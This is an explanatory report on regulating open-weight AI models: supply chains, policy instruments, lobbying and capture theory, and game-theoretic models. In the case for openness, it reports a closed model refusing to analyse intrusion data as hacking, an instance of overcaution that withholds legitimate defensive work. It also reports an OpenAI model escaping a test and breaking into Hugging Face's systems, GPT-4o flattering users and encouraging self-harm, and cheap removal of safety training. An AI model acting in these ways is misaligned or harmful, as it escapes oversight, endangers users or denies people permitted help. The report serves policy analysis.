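# Open-weight AI regulation and the businesses that depend on open models

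## What open-weight models are, who builds on them and how they could be restricted

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. The best known include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many businesses build on open-weight models because they can adapt them to their own work and pay little beyond the cost of the computing power to run them. Governments, especially the US government, have considered restricting some of these models for safety and national security reasons. Part of the burden would fall on companies that use the models but haven't trained any themselves, and these companies can lobby governments over the rules.

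### Weights and what a copy allows

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly until the output improves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The code that runs a model is short by comparison, so the file of weights holds most of what the developer paid for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, estimates that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

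Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, which keeps customers' data away from third parties. They can fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of their own examples until it drafts contracts or summarises support calls the way they want. They can also merge it with another model, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or train a second model on its outputs (distillation). The resulting models are called derivatives. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main online library of models. The same techniques can remove a model's refusals.

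Customers of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, send requests to servers run by the developer or a licensed partner and never hold the model's weights. The developer can watch for misuse, raise the price or retire the model.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term also has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires all the necessary code and parameters, plus either the data or a description detailed enough for others to rebuild something similar, under legal terms that the organisation approves. Llama doesn't meet this definition because Meta publishes the weights and the code for running the model but withholds the training code and attaches a restrictive licence. A business can adapt such a model within its licence, but it cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what went into it, and it relies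 on the developer for the next version. The looser usage is also common in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was referring to Kimi K3 when he said "Open source is not open season on American IP".

### From the chip to the customer

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, told the investigators that its customer-support assistant uses customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States and handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and that it has paid no Chinese developer, as the news agency IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The servers belong to a US service provider, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

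The chain begins with a chip maker, most often Nvidia. It sells processors both to those who train models and to those who run them, so it can gain from any model that people use, whoever made it. Alibaba, the developer, pays for the training and gives the weights away. Developers that do this hope to earn money from related products, such as cloud computing or paid versions. Stanford HAI, in *Beyond DeepSeek*, judged it uncertain whether these strategies would be viable in the long term, and the House committees found that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Some developers have started to charge through new licences that require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

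A model library, usually Hugging Face, stores the file and lets anyone download it for free. It earns money from paid accounts and from renting out computing power. The host, here the service provider, runs the weights on its own servers and charges by the amount of text processed or by the hour. Under a permissive licence, the host owes the developer nothing. Any rival can offer the same model, so hosts compete on price and speed. Airbnb, the downstream user, earns a commission on bookings and uses the assistant for support work that staff or a more expensive model would otherwise do. The guest pays for a room and seldom learns which model answered.

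Airbnb's money, then, reaches only the host and the makers of the host's chips. If the United States banned Qwen, Alibaba would lose no income from Airbnb, but the host would lose work and Airbnb would have to rebuild part of its product. The companies that would lose something immediately are American, and they can expect a better hearing in Washington than Alibaba. It is less clear how much Airbnb would lose. Its support agent uses 13 models, including Qwen, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*, so Airbnb could presumably shift some of Qwen's work to the others.

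### Ways to restrict open weights

Governments have at least six instruments, and they land on different links of this chain.

| Instrument | Who must comply | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on release | Developers within the government's reach | None |
| Mandatory testing before release | Developers; hosts and sellers too, if a pass is the condition of market access | None, unless the rule also covers use |
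| Liability for hosts | Hosts, and perhaps model libraries | Harder to find or rent; private copies keep running |
| Procurement ban | Government bodies, sometimes their contractors | Other private use continues |
| Entity List designation | Suppliers of the listed developer | Probably none |
| Ban on business use | Hosts and downstream users in the country | Businesses must take them out of service |

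Rules on release apply at the only point when a single company controls the weights. US federal agencies have twice declined to restrict release. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A January 2025 rule controlled the export of powerful models' weights but exempted models that were already public, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The US government also cannot forbid a foreign company, such as Moonshot in Beijing, to publish its weights.

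Mandatory testing would allow a model's release only after it passed checks for dangerous abilities, usually with a capability threshold that exempts small models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, argued in July 2026 for testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The article in Just Security proposes requiring models to pass before they can enter the American market, and notes that China already screens models, including foreign ones, before developers may offer them to the public. If a Chinese developer refused to take part, the requirement would instead apply to American hosts and users, for whom it would work much like a ban.

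Liability shifts the burden to hosts, which are few, often domestic and easy to find, but assigning blame is hard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution across borders. A host may therefore be serving a version whose dangerous trait was introduced several owners earlier. A cautious host would drop obscure models, which would affect a start-up that rents all its computing but hardly affect a business with its own servers.

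A procurement ban requires the least new law. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer and technology investor who wrote for the Atlantic Council against broader bans, accepts that the federal government may decline to buy particular AI products. According to CDO Magazine, several US agencies had restricted certain Chinese AI platforms by July 2026, but private companies could still legally use them. A ban that extends to contractors could also affect what they sell to other customers, because a supplier may find it simpler to drop a model everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product.

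Commentators disagree about whether putting a developer on the Entity List would stop Americans from using its open weights. American suppliers need a licence to send goods or technology to a listed company, as Yicai Global reported of the Chinese developer Zhipu in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. A committee of officials adds companies by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote, under the procedure that the Bureau of Industry and Security set out when it listed Zhipu in January 2025. The licence requirement covers what Zhipu receives, whereas its weights go from Zhipu to American users. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) nonetheless describes listing as an effective ban on American access without a licence, while the Just Security article calls the idea of export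 controls on imports "puzzling". Zhipu's history supports the sceptics, since its weights have stayed public and Hugging Face, an American company, used its GLM 5.2 model in July 2026 and reported doing so. Listing might still deter companies with cautious legal departments.

A ban on business use would be the broadest restriction. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley made an earlier proposal along these lines and that officials returned to the idea after the release of Kimi K3, but that the United States had enacted no blanket ban as of 28 July 2026. One possible legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict commercial transactions after declaring a national emergency. The act is poorly suited to free downloads, since Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing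 that an order could block. Sanctions under the act also carry an exception for "informational materials", as an essay in the Harvard Law Review notes, which might or might not cover weights. A ban would also be hard to draft. Schnapper-Casteras asks how it would treat an American company running a Chinese model on local servers, a version that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative that someone later hosted in Europe. Amodei objects that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so banning business use would shield companies like his from competition without stopping attackers.

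### Why release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which the company cannot withdraw in the same way. Hugging Face can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can keep running it or post it elsewhere, even under another name. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

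Publishing a model's weights also removes one way for governments to restrict it, because the developer can no longer cut off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's closed Fable and Mythos models. It treated providing access to a model as an export, a legal theory that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called novel.

So the date of a rule matters nearly as much as its content. Once a model is released, officials have to deal with everyone who has a copy, including businesses that have built on it, rather than with one developer and one file. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that replacing embedded models can take months of work. Officials do have a reason to wait, because capabilities are hard to predict and use provides evidence. Many analysts suggest judging each release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models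 and other technologies already pose. But small increases can each look acceptable while the total risk climbs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Downstream users mostly benefit from the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. A company that holds a copy can keep running it if the developer raises its prices, tightens the licence on later versions or stops publishing. A rule on future releases would therefore deprive the company only of the next version, though that is a real loss because models age quickly. A ban on use would stop it from selling its current product, so businesses would probably fight a ban much harder.

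### The case for restriction and the case for openness

The case for restriction starts with the fact that users can remove an open model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for under $200 of computing, and nobody can monitor what happens on a private server. This mattered less when open models were weak. In September 2026, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Amodei worries more about biology, where an attack might take far less time to prepare than a defence. Chinese models raise separate concerns. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) cites five US government evaluations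 that found security vulnerabilities and alignment with Communist Party positions, and a DeepSeek model that complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. (The compliance matters less than it seems to, because anyone can cheaply remove an American open model's refusals.) The House committees also fear a dependence on Chinese models that Beijing could later exploit.

The case for openness is partly economic. Open weights let a start-up, a hospital or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices, and they protect customers from being locked into one supplier, as Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued. Several of its signatories sell the chips and servers that open models run on, but people with less to gain support parts of its argument. Outside researchers can examine an open model far more closely than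 a closed one, and speakers of minority languages can adapt it when no company would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. When an OpenAI model escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, a closed American model refused to analyse the intrusion data because it mistook the request for hacking. Hugging Face then analysed the data successfully by running GLM 5.2 on its own machines. The Nvidia letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but denies that prohibition is the right answer.

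Neither case settles what governments will do, because the companies along the chain have their own interests and some ways to put pressure on governments. Does dependence on open weights lead businesses to lobby, or do most of them leave that to others? When they do lobby, does it have a lasting effect on the rules?

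## Interest-group theory: who lobbies, who stays out and what counts as capture

Businesses that build on open-weight models share an interest in keeping those models legal, but a shared interest isn't enough to produce a lobby. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), when many scholars assumed that groups would pursue their common interests. If he was right, the companies that supply open models will do most of the lobbying, even where users together have more to lose.

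### Why users may leave lobbying to others

Olson (2008) restates the argument in the dictionary entry *collective action*, using the example of a farmer who would get a higher price for a crop under a tariff. The farmer gets the higher price whether or not they paid dues to the organisation that campaigned for the tariff, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money. Elinor Ostrom notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Qwen users are in the same position, because if a government drops a plan to ban the model, they all benefit, including those who did nothing.

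The problem gets worse as the group grows. If two identical firms would gain from a subsidy, each receives half the benefit of any lobbying it does, and each notices whether the other is contributing, so they can bargain. In a group of a million, each member receives only a millionth of the benefit. Large groups can still organise through what Olson calls selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Some unions make membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Hosts could found an association that gives its members technical support or cheaper computing. Organising this way usually takes years, though, and it doesn't help start-ups that don't exist yet.

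When members of a group have very different stakes, the one with the most to gain may act alone, and the rest then benefit without contributing. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

To illustrate how this could work for open models with invented figures, suppose a business runs one trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a year through an open model. It saves $2.50 per million tokens compared with a closed model, or $2.5 million a year, and switching would cost it $4 million. Over three years, a ban would cost the business $11.5 million, made up of $7.5 million in lost savings and the $4 million switching cost. Raising the chance of blocking the ban by one percentage point is therefore worth $115,000 to it. A host that earns $120 million a year from open models has $360 million in revenue at stake over the same period, so the same percentage point is worth up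 to $3.6 million to it. The host's actual stake is smaller, because revenue isn't profit and it could rent some of its servers to other customers. If it stood to lose only a third as much, the percentage point would still be worth about ten times what it is worth to the business using the model.

Suppose there are 100 such users. The first $1 million of lobbying would raise the chance of blocking the ban by one percentage point, the second by half a point and the third by a quarter of a point. The host pays for the first two, which are worth $3.6 million and $1.8 million to it, but not the third, which is worth only $900,000. No user would pay for any of the three alone, yet the third would be worth almost $2.9 million to the users together. Each could contribute $10,000 and gain $28,750, but each would do better still if the others paid and it didn't. The users therefore benefit from the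 host's lobbying without contributing, and the coalition spends less than its members' combined interest would justify.

Signing an open letter is much cheaper. If legal review and staff time cost a user $5,000, signing is worthwhile if it improves the odds by at least about 0.04 of a percentage point. The host also has good reason to ask users to sign, because a legislator will probably have more sympathy for a software company in their own district than for a distant seller of computing power. On this reasoning, suppliers would write the letters and pay the lobbyists, while users would supply signatures and stories. Some users might refuse even to sign, since defending Chinese models in a letter invites questions about whether they run one.

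In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, the economist Sam Peltzman recalls a case in which business users stayed out of a lobbying fight. In 1970–71 he served on a US government committee that wanted to let railroads and trucking companies compete more freely. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan. The businesses that shipped goods stood to gain from more competition but did not actively lobby for it. The plan failed after the House minority leader, Gerald Ford, told the committee that most of the 435 representatives had truckers and a union branch in their districts. This is one participant's recollection, and part of it does not fit Olson's theory well, because the railroads were few and large and stood to gain, yet they also kept quiet. Users of open models may also be more likely to lobby than the shippers were,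 because they would be defending something they already have rather than seeking a change.

### What industries ask for and how much they get

While Olson explained who pays for lobbying, George Stigler addressed what lobbyists want. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit, contrary to the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Industries give political parties votes and resources in return, and most voters never object because a policy that costs each of them a few dollars isn't worth studying.

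An industry may want subsidies, price controls, barriers to new rivals, or measures that affect substitutes and complements (products that people use together with its own). Stigler expected any industry with enough power to seek control over entry, because new rivals would otherwise share in whatever it won. He thought this was why US oil refiners preferred import quotas to cash. Butter producers, in another of his examples, want to suppress margarine and encourage bread. An open model is a substitute for a closed developer's product and a complement to a host's service. It is also a complement to Nvidia's chips, but if open models were banned, much of their work would move to closed models, which also need chips. Nvidia would lose sales only to the extent that total computing fell, though it might also end up with fewer and more powerful customers.

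The farmers in Stigler's study of truck weight limits are the closest parallel to downstream users of open models. In the early 1930s, railroads wanted American states to limit the weight of trucks, which were taking their business, while farmers owned nearly a million trucks. Stigler compared states' weight limits with the number of farm trucks, the average length of a rail journey and the quality of the roads. For four-wheel trucks, every ten additional trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers were associated with a limit about 340 pounds higher. Limits were also higher where rail journeys were long, since trucks threatened the railroads less there. The three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

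These are correlations across fewer than 50 states, so they can't show that farmers caused the looser limits. They do suggest that even users too numerous to organise easily can soften a restriction that their supplier's rivals want. One reason, according to Stigler, is that a political party may itself take up the cause of an industry as large as agriculture to win its members' votes. Politicians could do the same for businesses that use open models, although those businesses account for far fewer voters than farmers did in 1930.

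Stigler's theory had one interest winning each contest. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put it into mathematical form and found that the winner wouldn't get everything. In Peltzman's model, a regulator chooses whom to favour, and by how much, so as to maximise a political majority:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters and n the number who benefit. A beneficiary supports the regulator with probability f, which rises with the benefit per person. Someone who pays opposes the regulator with probability h, which rises with the burden. As more money moves from payers to beneficiaries, each extra dollar wins less support and provokes more opposition. The regulator stops when another dollar would lose as much support as it won, which happens before the favoured industry has received all it could take.

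For open weights, this implies that closed developers probably wouldn't get a complete ban, even from a sympathetic government, and that hosts wouldn't get a complete exemption. But this is a weak prediction, because almost any compromise would fit it. The model is more useful for its implications about differences within a group, which bear on capability thresholds.

Both theories are also weak at explaining how regulation begins. In the 2022 collection, Peltzman concedes that industries have opposed new regulation too often for Stigler's account of its origins to hold. In the same collection, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter points out that established drug makers fought the US drug laws of 1938 and 1962, although they stood to benefit most from them. Peltzman argues that companies and lobbyists oppose new rules because they have invested in learning to work with the existing ones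 and don't want to lose that investment. This should help the open-weight coalition wherever open models are already legal, because the coalition only has to prevent a change.

But the advantage can disappear. Ford, who had killed the transport plan in 1971, revived it as president in 1975. Within five years every item on the old committee's agenda was law, and the truckers' lobby had largely collapsed. Peltzman credits inflation, which made falling prices politically valuable, and the rising cost of keeping a bankrupt railroad running. A serious attack using a downloaded open-weight model might similarly make it harder to justify keeping the existing policy.

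### Where open-weight rules fit in Wilson's scheme

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether people perceive the benefits and the costs as falling on a few or on many. Engstrom (2013) notes that concentrated and diffuse costs and benefits create unequal stakes. Wilson identified four resulting kinds of politics. The last column of the table applies his scheme to open-weight models.

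| Type of politics | Benefits | Costs | Possible open-weight rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Widespread | Widespread | A small levy on all business use of AI to pay for monitoring open models |
| Client | Concentrated | Widespread | An exemption for open models from a general safety law |
| Entrepreneurial | Widespread | Concentrated | Testing before release, at the developer's expense |
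| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | A ban on open models that compete closely with closed ones |

In client politics the few who benefit usually win, because nobody else has much reason to resist. In entrepreneurial politics a restriction goes against the organised side's interests, so it tends to pass only when a politician or campaigner makes the public care about it, often after a scandal or disaster. In interest-group politics two organised sides oppose each other while most of the public takes little notice.

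A ban on the business use of Chinese models could fit more than one of Wilson's types. Supporters would say it protects everyone from espionage and cyberattack at the expense of a few hosts, which would make it entrepreneurial politics. Opponents would point to the closed developers who would gain customers, which would make it interest-group politics. Because Wilson's types depend on perceived costs and benefits, each side has reason to fight over how the ban is described as well as over the ban itself.

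Downstream users are also hard to classify. Their losses might be large in total but small for most companies. In Olson's argument, the loss to each company matters more than the total, so most users would have little reason to lobby, like consumers facing a modest price rise. But a company whose entire product depends on one open model would have almost as strong a reason to lobby as a host would, though often much less money to do it with.

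### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that regulation is most likely to succeed when one group of supporters supplies a public justification and another supplies money and political effort. The title refers to American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day.

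Bootleggers and Baptists need not want the same rule. Yandle explains in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that Baptists might also favour a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not. Bootleggers therefore care about the details of a rule. Yandle's example is a 1977 US clean-air law that required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. Producers of high-sulphur coal did too, because it removed one reason to buy the cleaner kind.

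Both sides of the open-weight debate could form a pair of Baptists and bootleggers. People who worry about biological weapons or Chinese influence could play the Baptists for closed developers that would gain from restrictions. Researchers who want to inspect models, and people who fear that a few companies will control AI, could do the same for hosts and chip makers. The second pairing stretches Yandle's theory, which concerns the demand for regulation rather than resistance to it. The labels can also mislead, because one company may have both moral and commercial motives. For example, the testing that Dario Amodei supports could burden Anthropic's open rivals, but he opposes the ban on business use, which would burden them more.

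A better way to look for bootleggers is to ask who supports a costly detail that adds little to the stated purpose. In a testing rule, that might be a fee only large developers could afford, or a requirement to monitor every user, which no open developer can meet once it has published the weights. On the other side, it might be an exemption for every open model, however dangerous. The public argument matters too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later application of Yandle's theory, finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly from one administration to the next. A coalition that wins by promising scientific openness under one president may need to talk about competition with China under another, even though its financial interest is the same.

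### How a capability threshold can split the coalition

In Peltzman's model, a regulator can weaken opposition without giving up the policy. If the regulator must impose a fixed total burden on a group whose members differ in how much they can lose and how strongly they would react, it minimises opposition by imposing different burdens on different members, and sometimes by subsidising some of them. A capability threshold could divide open-model businesses in this way.

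Many users don't need the most capable models. A business that sorts invoices or answers routine support questions may prefer a cheap mid-range model that runs quickly on modest hardware. In the invented example, suppose a rule bans only open models above some threshold, and 80 of the 100 users run models below it. Those 80 now have little at stake and little reason to sign a letter. If 40 percent of the host's revenue from open models comes from models above the threshold, it still has $144 million at stake. It would pay for the first $1 million of lobbying, which is worth $1.44 million to it, but no longer for the second, which is worth $720,000, so its lobbying budget falls by half.

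A government could widen the split by helping the exempt users, for instance by subsidising domestic mid-range models. It could also exempt small companies. Stigler observed that political decisions tend to favour small firms more than markets do. His example was the 1959 US oil import quotas, which let the smallest refiners import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. If small companies were exempt, the hosts would lose their start-up allies, who are probably their most persuasive witnesses at a hearing.

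Several things could keep the coalition together. Developers often make mid-range models by distilling larger ones, so restricting the largest models could eventually make smaller ones worse. A fixed capability threshold would also cover more products as ordinary models improved. Users who expected these effects would have a reason to object immediately, although a problem that may be three years away is easy to ignore, and regulators could raise the threshold over time. A ban on all Chinese models should unite users whom a capability threshold would divide, because it would affect users of a small Qwen model as well as users of Kimi K3. A government that mainly fears dangerous capabilities can exempt most businesses and still achieve its aim, but one that mainly fears dependence on China cannot, because the widely used mid-range models are a large part of what worries it.

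### What counts as capture

Critics often call a rule "captured" simply because it suits an industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard. For them, capture means that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

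1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Stigler had used a looser standard. He held that researchers should infer a policy's purpose from its effects, so a rule that benefited an industry counted as evidence that the industry was behind it. Carpenter objects that an unbiased regulator can also favour established firms, because it has more data about them and is less uncertain about their products. An agency that tested AI models might approve a new model from a familiar developer faster than one from an unknown open-weight start-up, even if nobody had lobbied for it to do so.

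Evidence of motive doesn't prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the federal railroad commission, because it could become useful to the railroads. The letter shows only what one interested observer expected, though scholars have cited it ever since as proof of capture. Similarly, a leaked message in which a closed developer hoped that testing would hurt its open rivals would establish a motive, but it would not show that the developer had changed the rule or that the rule was bad for the public.

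A case against closed developers would have to allege the kind of capture that concerned Stigler, in which established firms obtain barriers to entry. If the public interest is to restrict a release only when the danger it adds outweighs its benefits, the accuser would have to identify a stricter rule, such as a testing requirement that kept out harmless open models, and show that closed developers had pressed for the extra strictness and had probably caused it. A rule that stopped only dangerous models would not count as capture, however much closed developers profited from it.

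The open-weight coalition would face a different charge, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry makes regulation weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. An exemption for open weights might support the charge if it covered models as dangerous as the regulated closed ones, and if drafts, meeting records or interviews showed that hosts and open developers had obtained it. A single exemption wouldn't be enough, because the definition requires a consistent or repeated pattern. Carpenter and Moss also think that weakening a rule through elected lawmakers is less likely to count as capture than weakening it inside an agency, where voters have less say. That makes the charge harder to prove against a coalition that openly persuades a legislature to reject a bill.

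Proof of capture would not automatically justify scrapping the rule. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. A testing law with an unfair fee might still prevent enough harm to be worth keeping while legislators changed the fee.

Both sides can reply that lobbying for one's own interest isn't capture when it also serves the public interest. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his chapter in the 2014 book, Carpenter says that a match between policy and an industry's wishes proves little, partly because public and industry interests may coincide. If the gains in security and competition from open models outweigh the added danger, a host that helps defeat a ban serves the public as well as itself. So does a closed developer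 that helps pass a rule against a model that would have made biological weapons easier to build.

The reply is sound, but it moves the argument to what the public interest is, and informed people disagree about that for open weights. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from laws that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This works poorly where legislators have not decided what they want, as with most proposals to restrict open models. In those cases, a researcher would have to defend an estimate of the risks and benefits, preferably one made before it was clear which side had won.

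*Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to call a rule captured when they had not got their way, which is a reason for caution about the accusations of capture made over AI in 2026. Officials can also make bad policy without industry influence. Andrei Shleifer, an economist who contributed to the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, blames many failures on ideology, ignorance or agencies with too narrow a mission. For example, a security agency might ban too many foreign models if it considered only their dangers, while a commerce department concerned only with lost sales might ban too few.

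## Formal models of how openness rules change what developers and users do

Interest-group theory starts from what each company stands to gain or lose. Those gains and losses are hard to estimate for rules about open-weight models, because a developer may respond to a new rule by changing its prices or no longer releasing weights, and its users then adjust too. Several economists and computer scientists have built small mathematical games to work out the result. In most of these games, a developer trains a general-purpose model and a downstream user adapts it to a particular job.

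### A game with one developer and one user

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a game in which two companies pay to improve a model and share the revenue. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adds a regulator that rewards openness to this game. Openness runs from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (every component public, with no limits on use). A developer whose model falls below the regulator's threshold pays a penalty, which represents the duties that open models avoid under laws such as the EU's AI Act.

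The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces the threshold t and the penalty p.
2. The developer and the user bargain over s, the developer's share of revenue from a closed model.
3. The developer chooses the model's openness, w.
4. The user decides whether to adopt the model and how far to improve it, from initial performance q₀ to final performance q.

Revenue equals q, and the payoffs are:

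Developer: (e·w + s·(1 − w))·q − q₀·w − c·q·(1 − w) − p, with p due only if w is below t

User: (1 − s·(1 − w))·q − (q − q₀)²/w − c·q·w

Here c is the cost of running the model and e is a side benefit of openness, such as reputation, both per unit of revenue. When the developer opens the model, it gives up licence income and pays q₀·w for documentation and risk management, but it runs fewer servers. The user's cost of improving the model then falls by a factor of w, but the user has to run more servers of its own.

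The solution starts with the user's decision, which comes last, and works backwards. The user keeps improving the model until a further improvement would cost more than it earned, which gives q = q₀ + w·(1 − s·(1 − w) − c·w)/2. The developer anticipates this when it chooses w, and both companies anticipate w when they bargain over the share. Qiu and colleagues mainly use Nash bargaining, in which the two companies settle on the share that maximises the product of their payoffs.

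Qiu and colleagues solved the game for a weak model (q₀ = 0.1, c = 0.05, e = 0.1), both without a rule and with a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05. The other two rows of the table follow from the same formulas.

| Rule | What the developer does | Final performance | Developer's payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps the model almost closed | 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Threshold 0.6, penalty 0.02 | Keeps it closed and pays | 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
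| Threshold 0.6, penalty 0.05 | Opens it to 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.058 | 0.109 |
| Threshold 1, penalty 0.12 | Withdraws it | None | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the companies agree on s = 0.97. This share applies only to the closed 40 percent, so the developer takes 39 percent of revenue. The user's payoff is then 0.612 × 0.2746 − 0.1746²/0.6 − 0.03 × 0.2746, or 0.109.

Both companies do better than without a rule, yet the developer would not have opened the model voluntarily. At that share it could have earned about 0.092 by staying closed, so the penalty has to exceed roughly 0.035 to change its mind. (The paper's general formula for the break-even penalty gives 0.195 here, which contradicts its own example. The formula assumes that the user improves a closed model as much as an open one.)

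A penalty of 0.02 is too small to change the developer's choice. The developer pays it and recovers half by bargaining for a larger share, so the user pays half the fine for the developer's decision. With a threshold of 1, a developer that complied would lose money, because its only income would be the side benefit. A penalty of 0.12 is more than the developer could earn from a closed model, so it leaves the market.

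### Which openness rules users should want

Under this model, users should favour a threshold that developers can afford to meet and a penalty large enough to make them comply. Users should oppose a definition of openness so strict that developers would rather pay the penalty or withdraw. Requiring developers to release all their training data might have that effect.

The user's interest is less clear when the base model is strong. With q₀ = 1 and c = 0.01, the developer and the user each earn about 0.49 without a rule. Qiu and colleagues describe a region in which raising the threshold then moves money from the developer to the user. Calculations from their formulas give the developer about 0.11 and the user about 0.53 under a strictly enforced threshold of 0.5. At 0.3, the user gets only about 0.40, less than with no rule, because opening the model costs more than the improvements bring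 in. A developer would oppose the stricter rule much more strongly than a user would support it.

All these rules reward openness, whereas the main American proposals would restrict it. Qiu and colleagues don't model a ban or a cap on openness, but the payoffs in their model suggest that a cap would hurt most users, especially those whose alternative is an expensive closed model. If the revenue share stays fixed, the user's payoff rises with openness whenever the developer's cut, s, is larger than the cost of running the model, c.

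### When safety duties fall on users alone

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a similar game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to ask who should carry a safety duty. The developer brings a model to an initial level of safety, and the user raises it further. Each pays the square of the safety it adds, and total revenue equals the final safety level. Without regulation, they split revenue evenly, each adds 0.25, and each earns 0.1875 after costs.

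Suppose a regulator requires the user, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the 0.50 they already achieve. If the split stayed even, the developer could stop investing in safety because the user would have to make up the difference. The developer's payoff would rise to 0.245 and the user's would fall to 0.005. If they can renegotiate, the developer's share rises to 88 percent. The developer then earns 0.370, the user earns nothing, and safety is 0.49.

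The zero comes from an odd assumption, that the two companies choose the split with the highest total payoff, however unequal. The backfiring is more robust. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split that gives both companies something, some weak safety floor on the user lowers safety, and they find the same in simulations of three other bargaining rules. The fall in safety is tiny in this example, but the shift in money is much larger and gives a developer a reason to support rules that bind only its customers.

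Imposing duties on both the developer and the user can benefit both companies. With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the user, each earns 0.25 and safety doubles. They couldn't reach this result by agreement, because the user would gain by cutting its effort once the developer had invested. Laufer and colleagues suggest that companies may therefore ask for regulation, because it makes the other side's commitment enforceable.

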